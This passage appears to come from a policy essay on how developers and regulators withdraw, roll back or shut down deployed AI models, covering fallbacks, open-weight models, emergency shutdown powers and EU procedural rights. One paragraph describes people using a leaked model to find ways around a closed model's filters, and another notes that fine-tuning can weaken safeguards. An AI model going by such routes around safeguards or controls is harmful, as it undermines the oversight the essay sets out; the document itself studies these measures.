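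Developers face less resistance if they withdraw a system early. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. For systems that stay in use longer, they want developers and customers to agree on fallbacks in advance, particularly where an interruption could endanger people. An emergency service might keep its access while other customers lose theirs, or it might fall back on an earlier version, ordinary software or human operators. The contract should require such a plan and permit the developer to impose corrections. It should also exempt the resulting downtime from any guarantee of continuous service, since a developer that owes customers money for every hour offline has a reason to restore a dangerous model too soon.

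The most obvious fallback is an earlier version. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, which keeps this option open. But a stored model isn't ready to use. The company would have to find computers to run it and add current safeguards, and customers would have to check that their software still worked with it. The old version may also have the same fault. Stored weights can also be stolen, and a promise to keep every model is hard to reconcile with the most extreme measure O'Brien and colleagues list, which is to destroy one.

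Changing supplier takes more work than restoring an old version. Tran says that for an essential public service it can involve rewriting applications, transferring large datasets, replacing the software that checks identities and monitors the system, rebuilding any specially trained models, and retraining staff. The US Defense Department, for instance, had the authority to drop Claude but took months to do so. Tran considers a list of other suppliers or a contractual right to leave weak evidence that an organisation could switch. Better evidence would be a trial in which it exported its data or moved to another system, along with a funded plan and staff who know how to carry it out.

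Cornelißen advises software developers to write their programs so that changing models means altering a setting. He also advises project managers to have their teams run through a switch to a second supplier or a self-hosted model once, even if nobody builds a complete replacement. A second supplier helps less if its model has the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a newly discovered dangerous ability is likely to be in most models above a certain size, developers will need to coordinate their response.

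For many services the last fallback is a person, but people lose skills they don't use. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, though, a hospital that plans to fall back on its doctors needs to have them work without the software regularly, and to accept that they may miss some growths it would have caught.

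Rehearsals can reveal which of these fallbacks work. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that AI companies, their computing suppliers and government agencies regularly talk through an imagined emergency together. This tests whether people know their roles, but not whether the replacement can handle peak demand. To test that, an organisation has to switch the system off for a while. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, also recommends that responders preserve evidence. A team that restores the old version in a hurry may erase the records that would have explained the fault.

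Tran concedes that keeping staff, testing migrations and maintaining fallbacks may reduce efficiency in the short term, and that no organisation can remove every dependency. He does not quantify the loss. It would make sense to concentrate these measures on services whose interruption could hurt someone, and to leave less important services without them.

### Models that anyone can download

O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models that the developer can still control, because the restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model's weights are public. The developer can then withdraw the model by no longer offering the file and asking other websites to remove it, but it cannot recall the model, because it has no list of everyone with a copy and no way to disable those copies. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from the EU's rules on models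 with systemic risk, as Arab 48 notes. The Commission could therefore ask a developer for a recall that it could not carry out.

Governments would still have some influence over the computers that run the largest models, because this hardware is expensive and few people own it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need emergency shutdown powers, and notes that an AI system is relatively straightforward to switch off while it remains inside data centres. The owners of those data centres would first have to know which customers were running the model. Shutdown powers would also do little to stop smaller models that run on an ordinary computer.

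A downloadable model can also make other companies' models harder to correct. In another scenario from *Deployment Corrections*, people use a leaked model to find ways around the filters on a more capable closed model, faster than its developer can block them. The developer considers keeping the closed model available to approved customers, but decides that attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

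*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a serious case for the other side, arguing that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. A hospital with its own copy of a model can retrain it on the kinds of patients the model misjudges, without waiting for the developer to agree that there is a fault. No developer or government can take away a version that works well. If GPT-4o's weights had been public, the people who protested against its retirement could have kept using it. In Tran's terms, open weights give users an alternative that remains available whatever the supplier decides.

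But each repair reaches only the people who install it, and it may cause new problems. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that retraining a model on harmless examples can weaken its safeguards, even when nobody intends this. Open weights help most with faults that hurt the user and least with those that hurt other people. A hospital whose model misreads scans has a strong reason to fix it, but someone using a model to attack other people's computers has no reason to fix whatever makes that possible, and nobody else can fix their copy.

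### Protecting people from a mistaken withdrawal

A regulator may misjudge a fault, or use a withdrawal to punish a company it dislikes. Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) is meant to prevent this by giving companies procedural rights. An authority must state the exact grounds for its order and tell the company how and by when to challenge it. The company must also have at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts. If the matter is too urgent, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the order. These rules cover orders under Article 79 of the AI Act, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* quotes a passage in the Act's preamble that extends them to providers of general-purpose models.

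A company can also fix a system faster when the authority states its grounds for acting. Anthropic's engineers had to work out what had prompted the US government's letter about Fable 5, whereas an EU authority would have had to tell them. But the ordinary EU procedure is slow, with ten working days for a response and another 15 for the company to comply, which adds five weeks to the evaluation. The urgent route is therefore likely to matter most for a frontier model, and the company's main protection under that route is the later review.

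Article 18 leaves the details of appeals to national law, including whether the system can be used during the appeal. A small company might go bankrupt before it wins if its system has to stay out of use. But if the system stays in use, a company with a dangerous product has a reason to appeal even when it expects to lose. To avoid both problems, the authority could restrict only the disputed function during the appeal, or let approved customers keep using the system.

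Companies also need to know what they must do to get a system back into use. In April 2023 the Italian authority published conditions for ChatGPT, including clearer information about how OpenAI used people's data and a way for people to object to that use. OpenAI made changes and restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it. For more dangerous faults, O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing, ideally with outside experts, and an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model found capable of causing a catastrophe. If no repair is good enough, the developer should retire the model.

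O'Brien and colleagues describe a more developed procedure for this decision in vaccine trials. When a participant in a Covid-19 vaccine trial became seriously ill, the company had to tell the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended whether to resume, and regulators could accept its advice or ask for more information. AstraZeneca needed approval in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the UK to continue one trial. This process was slow at a time when delay could lead to deaths, but it prevented the company from restarting the trial on its own judgement.

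A decision to leave a system running deserves the same scrutiny. Tran argues that an institution can reject a challenge and still be corrigible if it records its reasons and safeguards and can revise the decision later. Article 18 gives companies a right to be heard but gives no such right to people harmed by a system. The AI Act lets those people complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to give them a reasoned answer.
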